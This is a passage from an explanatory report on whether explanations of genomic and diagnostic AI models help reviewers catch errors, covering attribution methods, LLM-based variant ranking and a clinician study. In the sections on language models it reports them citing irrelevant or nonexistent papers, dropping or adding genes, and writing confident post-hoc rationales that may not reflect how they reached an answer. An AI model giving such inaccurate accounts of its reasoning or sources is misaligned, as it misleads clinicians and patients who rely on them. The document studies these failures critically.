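Zhou and colleagues then tested explanations of a prediction with a known answer. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to short stretches of DNA and switch genes on or off. The researchers trained three genomic models (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3, or NTv3) to predict whether each of five transcription factors binds to a given sequence. They used about 289,000 sequences for training and kept chromosome 9 for testing.

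The five methods used to explain the predictions were in silico mutagenesis, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and the Categorical Jacobian. LIME makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple formula to the resulting outputs. The Categorical Jacobian measures how much a change at one position alters the model's predictions at the other positions.

If the methods found the same reasons, they would rank the bases in a similar order. A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over all models and transcription factors, the correlation between two methods was highest for in silico mutagenesis and LIME (0.373) and lowest for integrated gradients and the Categorical Jacobian (−0.021).

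These correlations make the disagreement look worse than it is, because most bases hardly affect the prediction and their ranking is largely noise. Comparing each method's 20 most important bases is fairer. The closest pair, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, shared about 13 of their 20 (49.4% of all the bases that either method chose). Methods can also differ without either being wrong, because they measure different things. But a reviewer normally sees only one map, and another method could have given her a quite different one.

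Retraining a model can change the explanation too. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained ten networks of the same design on the same data to predict height from more than half a million variants, changing only the random order of training. Across the ten networks, the standard deviation of a typical variant's importance was 40% to 50% of its average. They also compared explanation methods by adding 400 artificial variants with known effects to the data and by testing the methods on decoys with no effect. The best method overall was the simplest, which only measures how steeply the output changes with each input.

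*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) explains why accurate models can have unstable attributions. Training rewards a model for correct predictions, whether or not its output changes smoothly from one sequence to the next. If the output changes abruptly between similar sequences, the attributions are noisy. Statistical corrections can reduce this noise.

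### Whether the highlighted bases were the right ones

Zhou and colleagues used UniBind, a database of binding sites, as their reference. For each sequence with a known site, they found the site-length stretch with the highest total importance and measured how much of it overlapped the site. Overlap ranges from 0 (a complete miss) to 1 (a perfect match). The table gives their results for NTv3.

| Transcription factor | Binding site | Accuracy of the predictions | Overlap with the true site |
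|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long and distinctive | 95.0% | Median above 0.5 for every method |
| MAX | Long and distinctive | 88.5% | Medians of about 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Only about 6 bases | 94.1% | Medians of about 0.2 to 0.4, but near 0 for the Categorical Jacobian |
| SP1 | In DNA rich in G and C | 87.2% | Near 0 for the vast majority of sequences |
| TBP | In DNA rich in A and T | 85.3% | Near 0 for the vast majority of sequences |

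The explanations worked for CTCF, where many of the highlighted regions matched the binding site almost perfectly. A developer could publish only accurate CTCF maps, and readers would not learn how the methods perform on SP1. MAX was also expected to be easy, but the methods did poorly on it.

NTv3 was right about SP1 for 87% of the test sequences, but the highlighted regions almost never matched the binding sites. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the composition of the surrounding DNA is responsible. SP1 binds in stretches rich in G and C, so a model can often give the right answer by recognising such a stretch without finding the site. If NTv3 does this, the highlighted regions could miss the site and still correctly show what the model uses. But the explanation methods could also be failing to find what NTv3 uses, and we can't tell which from the overlap between the highlighted regions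 and the binding sites.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Tests of faithfulness address this question by changing the input. In a deletion test, researchers mask the bases one after another, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and rerun the model each time. If the predicted probability of binding falls steeply, the explanation has identified bases that the model relies on. The result for the sequence is the area under the curve of these probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower values indicate a more faithful explanation.

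An insertion test starts with every base masked and restores the highest-ranked ones first. The probability should rise quickly, so a high value is good.

For CTCF, in silico mutagenesis produced the fastest fall in NTv3's predictions, while DeepLIFT and the Categorical Jacobian produced the slowest. Mutagenesis has an advantage because it already ranks bases by how much changing them affects the prediction. Across the five transcription factors, integrated gradients usually scored best, though its results varied widely between sequences. For SP1 and TBP, every method had deletion scores close to 1, so masking the supposedly most important bases hardly changed the predictions.

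We would expect this if NTv3 relies on overall composition. When the evidence is spread over hundreds of bases, no ranking can produce a steep fall, and a map with a few tall letters misrepresents how the model works, whichever letters are tall.

The tests can also mislead, since the probability may fall just because a sequence full of masked bases is unlike anything in the training data. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend masking the same number of randomly chosen bases for comparison.

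The audit covers transcription factor binding, not the classification of patients' variants, and other models might do better. But it shows that correct predictions can come with misleading explanations, even when the explanation method works well on an easier case.

### How an error gets past the reviewer

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model and adds no evidence about the patient's DNA. If misplaced reads lead the model to make a false call, the explanation of that call can therefore still be faithful.

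An explanation can therefore expose an error only if wrong outputs come with different explanations from right ones, and often they don't. Suppose a predictor gives high scores to variants at conserved positions, and 80 of 100 such variants are harmful. The explanation for all 100 scores is "conservation". This is faithful every time, but it doesn't distinguish the 20 harmless variants from the 80 harmful ones. Similarly, an explanation of a REVEL score would not reveal that the usual thresholds are wrong for *MSH2*.

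Where the explanations do differ, the reviewer still has to notice the difference. She can't work out what the network should have computed, so she judges whether the explanation is plausible. Zhou and colleagues warn that confirmation bias can affect such judgements, because people tend to remember the maps that fit their expectations and dismiss the others as noise.

A reviewer assessing a rare variant may have no expectation to compare with the explanation. An expert on a well-studied gene knows which parts of the protein matter and would be surprised by an explanation that highlighted something else. But if a gene has only six published cases, almost any feature near the variant could seem a reasonable cause.

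Some invented numbers show how much reassurance this leaves. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are wrong, and the explanations look odd to an expert for 30% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. For 1,000 outputs, this gives:

| | Explanation looks odd | Explanation looks normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Output is right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

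Of the 890 outputs with normal-looking explanations, 35 are wrong, or about 3.9%. The expert knew the risk was 5% before she saw any explanation, so she has learned very little. By Bayes' rule, a normal-looking explanation multiplies the odds of an error by 0.70 / 0.90, or 0.78. By comparison, even the weakest evidence code in a variant classification changes the odds by a factor of about two.

An odd-looking explanation is more informative, since the risk of error is higher when she sees one, at about 14% (15 of 110 outputs). But she would have to investigate all 110 to find those 15 errors, and she would still miss the other 35.

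If she doesn't know what to expect, the explanations might look odd for only 10% of the wrong outputs, the same share as for the right ones, and a normal-looking explanation would leave the risk of error at 5%. An independent test that catches 95% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the right outputs would lower the risk to about 0.3% among the outputs that pass. An explanation does harm if it persuades her to skip such a test.

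The conclusion depends on how often wrong outputs come with odd-looking explanations. If 90% of wrong outputs did, instead of 30%, a normal-looking explanation would lower the risk of error to 0.6%, and explanations would be a good check. A developer who claims that explanations help reviewers catch errors should therefore measure this percentage on both rare and well-known variants.

### What attributions can't reveal about a model

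Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, found that even methods with better mathematical foundations have a limit if they are complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output at the baseline. A method is linear if, for a model that just adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect.

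A predictor with one input, conservation on a scale from 0 to 1, can show the problem. The baseline is 0, where the score is 0.10. The girl's variant has a conservation of 0.7 and a score of 0.50. A complete method must give conservation an attribution of 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. In one model, the score could rise steadily with conservation. In another, it could rise to 0.80 at a conservation of 0.5 and be falling at 0.7. Slightly higher conservation would raise the girl's score in the first model and lower it in the second, but the attribution is 0.40 in both.

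Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with any question about how a model responds to small changes in an input. Suppose a reviewer uses only the attribution to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour. Her sensitivity is the chance that she recognises the behaviour in the hardest model that has it, and her specificity is the chance that she rules it out in the hardest model that lacks it. Then

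specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin does equally well, with 0.5 for each.

The theorem assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to include such awkward cases, as neural networks are, and that inputs can take many values. The second assumption fits a conservation score better than a DNA letter, which has only four possible values. The theorem also describes the worst case, and explanation methods might do better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets, and SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on almost all of them. Simpler methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

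They recommend choosing a precise question and answering it by running the model with changed inputs. For a single DNA letter, this is called in silico mutagenesis and takes one extra run. In one of their examples with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a noticeable response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. This method solves the problem of describing how the model behaves, but it can't show whether the model is right about the patient.

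*The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 preprint, extends these limits to rankings of correlated inputs. Suppose two measures of conservation nearly always agree. One trained model may rely on the first, and retraining may produce an equally accurate model that relies on the second. No ranking of the two measures can be faithful to both models and stay the same after retraining, so the only solution is to leave them unranked. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that every attribution method of this general type depends on assumptions, such as the choice of baseline, and that developers should publish these assumptions with the map.

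### Cues that nobody is looking for

A model can also reach good accuracy by relying on a cue that has nothing to do with the disease. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues built such models on purpose in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). For one model, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so that the model learned to estimate bone age from the tag. In others, the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

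Attribution maps could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew the cue and tested images that contained it, but the maps were much less reliable for the blur. When the researchers looked only at images without the tag or the stripes, as someone unaware of the cue might, the maps gave no clear sign of a problem. The maps also highlighted the tag in models that did not use it.

In a second experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model that identified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants who had not been warned about false cues gave the faulty models a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with one. The explanations raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the models. Among participants who had been warned, the median fell to 2 only when the explanation came from a method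 that tests for a concept the user names in advance.

DNA composition is more like the blur than the tag, because it is a property of the whole sequence and no single base stands out. This may be one reason the maps for SP1 were so poor.

Others were more hopeful. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and argues that some may detect unknown cues. These experiments are dated because they used image models that are small by today's standards, but more recent results from medicine are also discouraging. *Signal or noise?*, a study of models that read electrocardiograms, found attribution maps inconsistent, ambiguous and only loosely related to the models' reasoning. The audit by Zhou and colleagues is similarly discouraging for genomics.

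### Explanations that lead to a check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it helps a person verify the answer. The paper uses a maze as an example. If a program reports only that the maze has a way out, a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the program also draws the path, she can check it within seconds.

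Fok and Weld listed 29 comparisons from published experiments. In five, the explanation let people check the program's answer, and in all five the person and the program together did better than either alone. In the other 24, no such gain was clearly due to the explanation. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed a check, presumably knowing the results, so the pattern may be somewhat less clear than it looks.

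In their view, an explanation's faithfulness matters less for a single decision than one might think. If a language model attributes the girl's score to a lost splice site, the laboratory can test her RNA for abnormal splicing, even if the score came from something else.

A check may settle the question if it gives one result but not if it gives the other. For example, normal RNA in the girl's blood wouldn't prove that her variant is harmless.

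### Interpretable models and validation

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. With an interpretable model, there is no doubt that the explanation matches the calculation, because the reviewer sees the calculation itself. But the reviewer can follow the calculation and still not know whether its result is true. If a predictor adds 0.5 for a conserved position and 0.3 for a large change in the amino acid, the reviewer can confirm that the score is 0.8 but can't tell from the sum whether this particular protein tolerates the change. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which people did not make significantly better decisions with interpretable models than with post-hoc explanations.

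Interpretable models are most useful when a reviewer can check each input separately. In the girl's classification, the scientist can open the family's sequencing reads to see whether the 4 points for a new variant are justified. A network that takes raw DNA as input doesn't give the reviewer a list of separate inputs to check. Nagai and colleagues report that even the first layer of such a network reliably learns recognisable binding patterns only if developers strongly constrain its design.

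Others want validation instead of explanation. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy should come first, noting that doctors have long used effective drugs without knowing how they work. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam wrote in 2021 that explanations of individual decisions were a false hope and that thorough validation was a better safeguard.

Validation can also help with individual cases if it counts errors separately for different groups of outputs. In the worked example, the overall error rate of 5% might be 3% for nine-tenths of the outputs and 23% for the rest, perhaps those for variants in certain genes. A scientist who knows which group a variant belongs to then learns more about the risk of error than she would from the explanation, which only moved that risk to 3.9% or 14%.

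Validation still needs known answers, which rare variants often lack. İlgen and colleagues observe that better computation can't replace the missing biology. Laboratory assays can now test thousands of variants at once, but not for every gene. Explanations don't fill this gap, because an expert with no known cases to learn from has little basis for calling an explanation odd. For such variants, money will do more good if it is spent on an assay than on a better explanation.

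### Faults that show up across many cases

The best argument for explanations is that they help developers, who can compare many cases. At the invented rates of odd explanations, 30% for wrong outputs and 10% for right ones, an odd explanation is almost useless for judging a single output. But a developer who examines 200 wrong outputs and 200 right ones would expect about 60 odd explanations among the wrong outputs and 20 among the right ones. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, and she can then look for what the 60 have in common. Fok and Weld exclude this kind of work from their criticism, and mention regulatory audits as another good use.

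Google compared results over many sites and found that some experimental versions of DeepVariant inferred genotypes from read length. Nagai and colleagues describe other ways to pool evidence. One program groups the highlighted stretches from thousands of sequences to find recurring patterns. Developers can also insert a suspected pattern into many random sequences and average the change in the output, which reduces the effect of any one sequence's quirks. The SP1 result is also useful to a developer, who could next scramble the site, keeping the same proportion of G and C, and test whether the model still predicts binding.

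The defence has limits. When Adebayo and colleagues asked people to judge a whole model, much as a developer would, the participants still missed cues they did not already know about. Explanations help developers most when they already have a suspicion to test. Developers can also mislead themselves by relying on a few attractive maps, as the survey of 3,575 papers suggests many have.

Zhou and colleagues therefore ask developers to use at least three methods of different kinds, compare them with random importance scores, and report results for every test sequence. If the methods strongly disagree or do no better than random scores, developers should treat the explanations as unreliable and stop. For laboratory experiments, researchers should choose cases from the full range of importance scores, register them in advance, and publish the failures too.

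## Ranked diagnoses and classifications written by language models

A scientist with 300 of the girl's variants has to decide which to examine first. Ranking systems order the variants using her symptoms and the variants' effect scores. Some newer systems use a language model that also searches the literature and writes reasons for its ranking. A reviewer can check only some of those reasons.

### How a ranking system orders variants

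Boston Children's Hospital built a ranking model to look for missed diagnoses in old sequencing data. Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care*.

The model starts from the variant calls of the patient and, if available, the parents. Each month, software collects the patient's symptoms from the clinical notes and translates them into terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary in which "walks unsteadily" might become "Unsteady gait".

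Filters then remove most variants that are common, far from any protein-coding sequence or inconsistent with the family's pattern of inheritance. In Boston, about 29 variants per patient remained. The software describes each with 43 features. Some concern the variant call, such as the share of reads with the variant. Others concern the variant's frequency or likely effect, including the REVEL, AlphaMissense and SpliceAI scores. Three programs measure how well the gene matches the patient's symptoms. A neural network combines the features into a score from 0 to 1, which can be used to sort the variants. A variant with a REVEL score of 0.97 in a gene for deafness could therefore rank below the girl's variant, which has a REVEL score of 0.93, if hers is in a gene for childhood seizures.

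The hospital trained the network on 2,575 variants that laboratories had reported or confirmed, and on 53,223 others from the same patients that were not in the reports. More than half of the reported variants were VUS. A high score therefore means that a variant resembles those that laboratories report, not that it probably causes disease. The score is also not new evidence for a classification, because it already includes REVEL, population frequency and an automatic ACMG classification.

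Including a patient's symptoms makes a large difference to the ranking. *Integration of Machine Learning-Based Pathogenicity Prediction and Phenotype Matching Improves Variant Prioritization* tested DiagAI on 196 patients with a known diagnosis. DiagAI ranked the correct variant first in 42% of cases without HPO terms, which describe symptoms, and in 74% with them.

Results also depend on whether the variant is already known. *aiDIVA* compares several ranking systems on 3,041 solved cases. The best model ranked the correct variant first in about 90% of them, but according to the paper, this performance is expected only for variants already in a clinical database. The girl's variant is new, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to her.

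### Adding a language model

*LA-MARRVEL* adds a language model to AI-MARRVEL, an older ranking system. AI-MARRVEL lists candidate genes in which the patient has variants. The language model then ranks these genes several times, using the patient's symptoms, summaries of the genes and diseases, and the evidence on each variant. A voting method combines the rankings. It compares the genes two at a time, accepts the results with the largest majorities first, and skips any result that contradicts those already accepted.

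The combination of Claude and AI-MARRVEL put the right gene first in about 78% of cases. Claude models without AI-MARRVEL's list did so in only 12% to 15%, probably in large part because they lacked the patient's variants.

DeepRare gives the language model a larger role. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*. It accepts a doctor's notes, HPO terms, a VCF file or a combination of these, and works as follows:

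1. A language model extracts the symptoms from the notes, and software matches each one to an HPO term. It discards any symptom for which no term is similar enough.
2. The system searches the web, the medical literature and a bank of 67,795 earlier cases for similar symptoms. It also runs two older diagnosis programs.
3. If there is a VCF file, a conventional program called Exomiser filters and ranks the variants. Exomiser also supplies an ACMG category for the leading candidates, so the language model receives a classification and doesn't have to work one out.
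4. The language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, proposes a list of diseases, searches for more information on each, and removes those that no longer seem to fit. If none remain, the system starts again with a wider search.
5. Once the ranking is final, the language model writes a rationale for each disease, with links to sources. The software removes links that don't work.

At a hospital in Shanghai, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first for 69.1% of 168 patients with exome data, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser alone. The difference was smaller among 162 patients in Hunan, where the figures were 63.6% and 58.0%.

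With symptoms alone, DeepRare averaged 57%, ranging from 29% on records from a Boston hospital to 78% on a set of cases from research papers. The 78% may be too high, because DeepRare searches the literature and could find the published report on the patient it is being tested on. Zhao and colleagues removed identical cases from the case bank, but this doesn't remove them from the web.

In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) concluded that language models still diagnose rare diseases less accurately than older, specialised programs. This is compatible with the more favourable finding on DeepRare, because DeepRare includes such programs. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 alone put the right disease first in 27% of cases, and the full DeepRare system using it did so in 57%.

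### Classifying variants and extracting evidence

Language models can also help classify variants. A system might look up a variant's frequency, search for papers about it, decide which evidence codes apply and add up the points. Some developers give the model only one part of this work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed *AutoPM3* to extract evidence for PM3, a code that applies in recessive disease when a patient has the variant on one copy of a gene and a known pathogenic variant on the other. A reviewer can check the extracted evidence by finding the patient in the paper.

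In *Open-Source vs Proprietary GPT Models for Cancer Variant Interpretation*, Lin, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately GPT models classified 10,506 variants from a commercial tumour test. Accuracy was 77% for gpt-oss-120b, 73% for GPT-4o and 71% for gpt-oss-20b, so even the best model misclassified about 2,400 variants. Accuracy is a poor summary if most of the variants are VUS, because a program that always answered "uncertain" could score well. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and the other two in 2025, so newer models may do better.

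In *Benchmarking commercial large language models for gene–disease–phenotype extraction*, Yin, Leung and colleagues (2026) say that no systematic benchmark existed to test whether commercial models could reliably extract links between genes, diseases and symptoms from full papers. They built one from 406 papers on 180 genes linked to congenital heart disease and used it to test seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.

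A language model asked to rank genes can also leave some out. *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization* found that all the models tested did this often, in up to 56% of cases. Less often, they added genes that weren't in the input. GPT-4 made the fewest of these errors. A short program can catch them by comparing the input and output lists. The study also found convincing explanations that had no basis in fact, which such a program can't catch.

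A model may also repeat an outdated classification from its training data. Wilk and colleagues prefer systems that retrieve current database entries, since developers can update the entries without retraining the model. *ChatTogoVar*, by Mitsuhashi, Fujiwara and Yamaguchi (2026), looks up a variant's frequency and clinical significance in a database and adds them to the question before the language model answers.

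### Different answers to the same question

A language model can rank the same patient's possible diseases differently on each run, whereas DeepVariant always gives the same call for the same image. *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* measured this variation for ChatGPT-4 on general medical cases. Across five runs, the share of cases with the right diagnosis among the first ten stayed between 69% and 72%. But compared with the first run, the right diagnosis changed rank in more than half of the cases, moving up in 63 and down in 56, and stayed in the same place in 82. The cases weren't genetic, so the figures for variant classification could be different.

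A laboratory can ask a model the same question several times and have a person review inconsistent answers. *Extracting Clinical Guideline Information Using Two Large Language Models* did this for 385 recommendations on how genes affect drug treatment. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each classified every recommendation 20 times. The researchers accepted a classification if it made up at least 24 of the 40 answers, and reviewed the others by hand. A mistake can still pass this check if both models make it consistently.

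### Real papers on the wrong subject

A reviewer can open the papers that a language model cites, but they only help in checking its claims if they are relevant. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) checked whether cited papers were relevant, using 36 clinical scenarios about neuromuscular diseases. They looked up every PubMed identifier, the number that marks a paper in the main database of medical literature. GPT-5.4 gave no identifiers when it was not asked for them. The table shows the results for models told to support every clinical claim with an identifier.

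| Model | Identifiers | Paper on a neuromuscular disease | Real paper in an unrelated field | No such paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 88 (15.3%) | 455 (78.9%) | 34 (5.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 49 (11.8%) | 331 (79.8%) | 35 (8.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 163 | 17 (10.4%) | 135 (82.8%) | 11 (6.7%) |

Of the 577 paper identifiers Claude Opus 4.6 gave, 34 matched no paper, 455 belonged to papers on unrelated subjects, and 88 belonged to relevant papers. An automatic check that each paper exists would remove only the 34. Even the relevant papers might not support the claims attached to them.

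These models cited from memory. A system that searches first can copy the identifier from the record it found, and should do much better. Ahmed and colleagues built such a system, and all 203 of its identifiers led to relevant papers. They report 99% agreement between claims and sources in a sample of 200, but they counted a claim as agreeing if the paper's abstract did not contradict it. The abstract directly supported only 53% of the claims. GPT-4.1, another language model, made these judgements.

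Ten specialist physicians reviewed the references DeepRare cited in 180 cases and judged 95.4% of them reliable and relevant to its diagnosis. The errors included invented web addresses and irrelevant sources cited to support a wrong diagnosis.

However, a diagnosis with good references can still be wrong. Specialists also examined 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from DeepRare's top five diagnoses. They attributed only 2.5% of these failures to false statements and another 2.5% to misuse of sources. In 41%, the system had given the wrong weight to symptoms, and in 38.5% it had chosen a disease that closely resembles the right one. In most of these cases, a doctor who checked every reference would find little wrong. To catch the error, she would have to consider what other disease could explain the same symptoms.

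### One rationale, line by line

Suppose a language model writes the following rationale for the girl's variant.

| Line of the rationale | What a reviewer can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "The variant is absent from gnomAD (PM2, 1 point)." | The gnomAD entry and its coverage of the position | Whether gnomAD includes enough people of her ancestry |
| "Its REVEL score is 0.93 (PP3, 2 points)." | The score and the recommended thresholds | Whether those thresholds suit this gene |
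| "Neither parent has the variant (PS2, 4 points)." | The family's reads and the tests of parentage | Very little, if a second test agrees |
| "A published case describes the same variant in a boy with seizures." | Whether the cited paper exists and describes this variant | Whether the variant caused his seizures |
| "Her seizures, lack of speech and unsteady gait fit the gene's known disorder." | Her medical notes and published descriptions of the disorder | Whether another disorder fits better |
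| "The total of 7 points makes the variant likely pathogenic." | The addition and the cut-offs | Whether each code deserves its points |
| "I first considered a metabolic disease, but her gait pointed to this gene." | That she walks unsteadily | Whether her gait affected the ranking at all |
| "I am 95% confident." | Nothing in this one case | Whether such claims are right 95% of the time |

A reviewer with only a few minutes should check the parents' reads first, because the variant would be a VUS without the 4 points based on them. No points depend on the published case, so if it turns out to describe a different change in the same gene, the rationale contains a false statement but the total is still 7.

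DeepRare's language model writes its rationale after the ranking is final, so the rationale is a post-hoc explanation, and the line about the metabolic disease may not describe how the model reached its answer. A developer could test the claim about the girl's gait by deleting that symptom and running the system again. If the gene stays in first place, her gait probably mattered less than the rationale suggests. Because rankings also change by chance, the developer would have to run the case several times both with and without the symptom.

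Such a line can still be useful if it reminds the paediatrician to rule out a metabolic disease with a blood test. But it shouldn't count as evidence for the variant, and ideally a laboratory would keep it separate from the lines that cite records.

### How reviewers cut 310 variants to 45

In the Boston project, Rockowitz and colleagues used their model to rank variants from 2,144 patients. Earlier tests had reported no variant for 1,639 of them, and the earlier results for the other 505 were unknown. The model gave 310 variants in 253 patients a score of at least 0.5. A bioinformatician reviewed each of these variants, kept 57 and rejected the other 253.

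| Reason for rejection | Variants | Share of the 310 |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's symptoms did not match the gene | 169 | 54% |
| The inheritance did not fit the disease | 37 | 12% |
| The reads did not pass visual inspection | 25 | 8% |
| Effect predictors suggested a benign variant | 22 | 7% |

Of the rejected variants, only the 25 with poor reads were doubtful as variant calls. The others were rejected over whether they could explain the patient's illness. Mismatched symptoms were the most common problem, even though the model had already used symptoms in its score. This may be because the model compares lists of terms, while a person can read the notes and the literature.

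A genetic counsellor or a specialist in variant classification then reviewed the remaining 57 variants and rejected 12. Nine were already in the patients' records, and three did not match the symptoms closely enough. This left 45 variants in 42 patients. The patients' clinicians strongly suspected that the variant caused the disease in 33 patients, considered it a possible candidate in three, and found it a poor fit in six.

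The first review took an average of 5 minutes per variant, the second 3 minutes, and each patient's internal report 20 minutes. That adds up to about 43 hours, or 78 minutes for each of the 33 patients with a strongly suspected cause. This total excludes the clinicians' work afterwards, which was considerable because some patients had moved on and 24 cases needed a new doctor. By publication, only one patient had received a laboratory report of a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant, and five had received reports of a VUS that the team thought likely to help their care. Another 15 cases were still in progress.

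A reviewer can check every reason for rejection in the first review against the patient's notes, a disease catalogue, the reads or a predictor's score, without an explanation of how the neural network reached its result.

The model also did much worse on these patients than in validation. When Rockowitz and colleagues tested it on variants the laboratory had reported, 74% of the flagged variants in the pathogenic and likely pathogenic group were real findings. In the new patients, only 45 of the 310 flagged variants (15%) passed both reviews. A drop was to be expected, since the laboratory had already looked for a diagnosis in most of these patients and reported nothing. But a hospital that planned its staffing from the validation figures would need far more reviewers than it expected.

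### Diagnoses left off the list

The reviewers did not examine the other roughly 62,000 variants, which scored below 0.5. In validation, the model missed 17% of the pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants that the laboratory had reported, and 68% of the VUS. Reviewers can't catch these errors by studying the list or its explanations more carefully, because the missed variants aren't on it. The filters also remove some variants before the model can score them. The Boston system covers only single-letter changes and short insertions and deletions, so it can't find a large deletion.

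A hospital can recover more findings by listing more variants, but a longer list takes more time to review. Rockowitz and colleagues compare their model with the version of Exomiser used in the 100,000 Genomes Project, a large British study. Counting VUS as real findings, their model had 56% recall and 80% precision, while Exomiser had 84% recall and 57% precision. For every 100 real findings, their model would list 56 along with 14 false leads, and Exomiser would list 84 along with about 63 false leads. Reviewing Exomiser's 77 extra variants at 5 minutes each would take about six and a half hours and recover 28 more findings. However, the two systems were tested on different patients. The extra review would also recover far fewer findings in people with earlier negative results.

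DiagAI's first 20 genes included the right one in 97% of the 196 solved cases, so a reviewer who checked only those genes would miss the diagnosis in about six. The girl's paediatrician can reduce this risk by naming the genes she suspects, so that the laboratory examines them wherever they rank. The laboratory can also rerun the analysis as the girl's symptoms change and researchers link more genes to disease. When the Boston team began a second round, it found new candidate variants in patients it had already analysed.

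## What explanations do to clinicians' judgement

The Boston reviewers had no explanation of the ranking model's scores when they rejected most of its candidates. Researchers test whether explanations help people in this position by giving clinicians cases with known answers, showing them a model's output with or without an explanation, and counting their mistakes.

The experiment closest to the girl's case used faces instead of DNA. In the preprint *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 medical geneticists to diagnose children from 18 photographs.

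### Geneticists and photographs of faces

Each photograph showed either an unaffected child or a child with one of five genetic syndromes, such as Noonan or Kabuki syndrome. The geneticists chose one of the six answers and rated their confidence. They then saw the photograph again with a model's predictions and could change their answer. Eighteen geneticists saw only the predicted probabilities. The other 13 also saw a DeepLIFT map of the parts of the face that had influenced the model, and a score for the eyes, nose and mouth. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was wrong about a third of them.

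| Average change after seeing the model's output | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, model right | +0.190 | +0.146 |
| Accuracy, model wrong | −0.213 | −0.205 |
| Accuracy, all photographs | +0.056 | +0.031 |
| Confidence, model right | +0.296 | +0.409 |
| Confidence, model wrong | −0.056 | −0.154 |

An accuracy change of +0.190 means 19 more correct answers per 100. Wrong predictions reduced both groups' correct answers by about 21 per 100, so the explanations gave no visible protection against them.

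However, the groups were too small to settle the question. A rough calculation from the spread of the results puts the margin of error for the difference between the groups on wrong predictions at about ±0.18. The explanations could therefore have prevented nearly all of the damage or nearly doubled it. The researchers invited 124 geneticists, and those who chose to take part may have been unusually interested in AI.

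The overall figures depend on the share of wrong predictions, which the researchers set. If the model had been wrong about only a tenth of the photographs, the same reactions would have raised accuracy by 0.150 with predictions alone and by 0.111 with explanations, a difference that could still be due to chance.

The confidence ratings, on a scale from −2 to +2, are more encouraging. Explanations seem to have made people surer when the model was right and less sure when it was wrong, as a good explanation should, though again the numbers are too uncertain to show that the effect is real. The extra doubt did not lead to better answers when people had to choose one of six from a photograph. It might be more useful in a clinic, where a doubtful geneticist can order a genetic test.

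Clinicians can doubt a model's wrong answer without correcting it, as happened with one photograph of a child with Kabuki syndrome. The model gave a probability of 89.5% to another condition, 22q11.2 deletion syndrome. The map highlighted the eyebrows, which can look distinctive in Kabuki syndrome, so it pointed towards the right diagnosis. The geneticists who saw the map were less confident in the wrong answer, yet their accuracy fell more than the other group's. An expert on the research team thought that many clinicians don't know about the eyebrows, and those clinicians couldn't have used the map to spot the error.

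The model also helped least with subtle features, where a geneticist would most want help. Accuracy fell slightly in both groups on the nine photographs with subtle features, by 0.023 without explanations and 0.083 with them. It rose by about 0.14 in both groups on the nine with more obvious features.

Most participants did not like the explanations. Those who saw them rated the usefulness of each output on a scale from −2 to +2, and the averages were 0.54 for the predictions, −0.44 for the maps and −0.55 for the facial region scores. More than a third of the ratings for the maps were −2. In written comments, 9 of 13 people who saw only predictions called the tool helpful, compared with 3 of 11 who also saw explanations.

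### From faces to variants

A geneticist can form a diagnosis from a face before she sees the model's answer, and she can check any feature the map highlights, such as an eyebrow. A scientist assessing a missense change can't see whether it is harmful by looking at it, and she usually has no first impression to compare with an effect score, so she may rely on the score more than the participants relied on the predictions.

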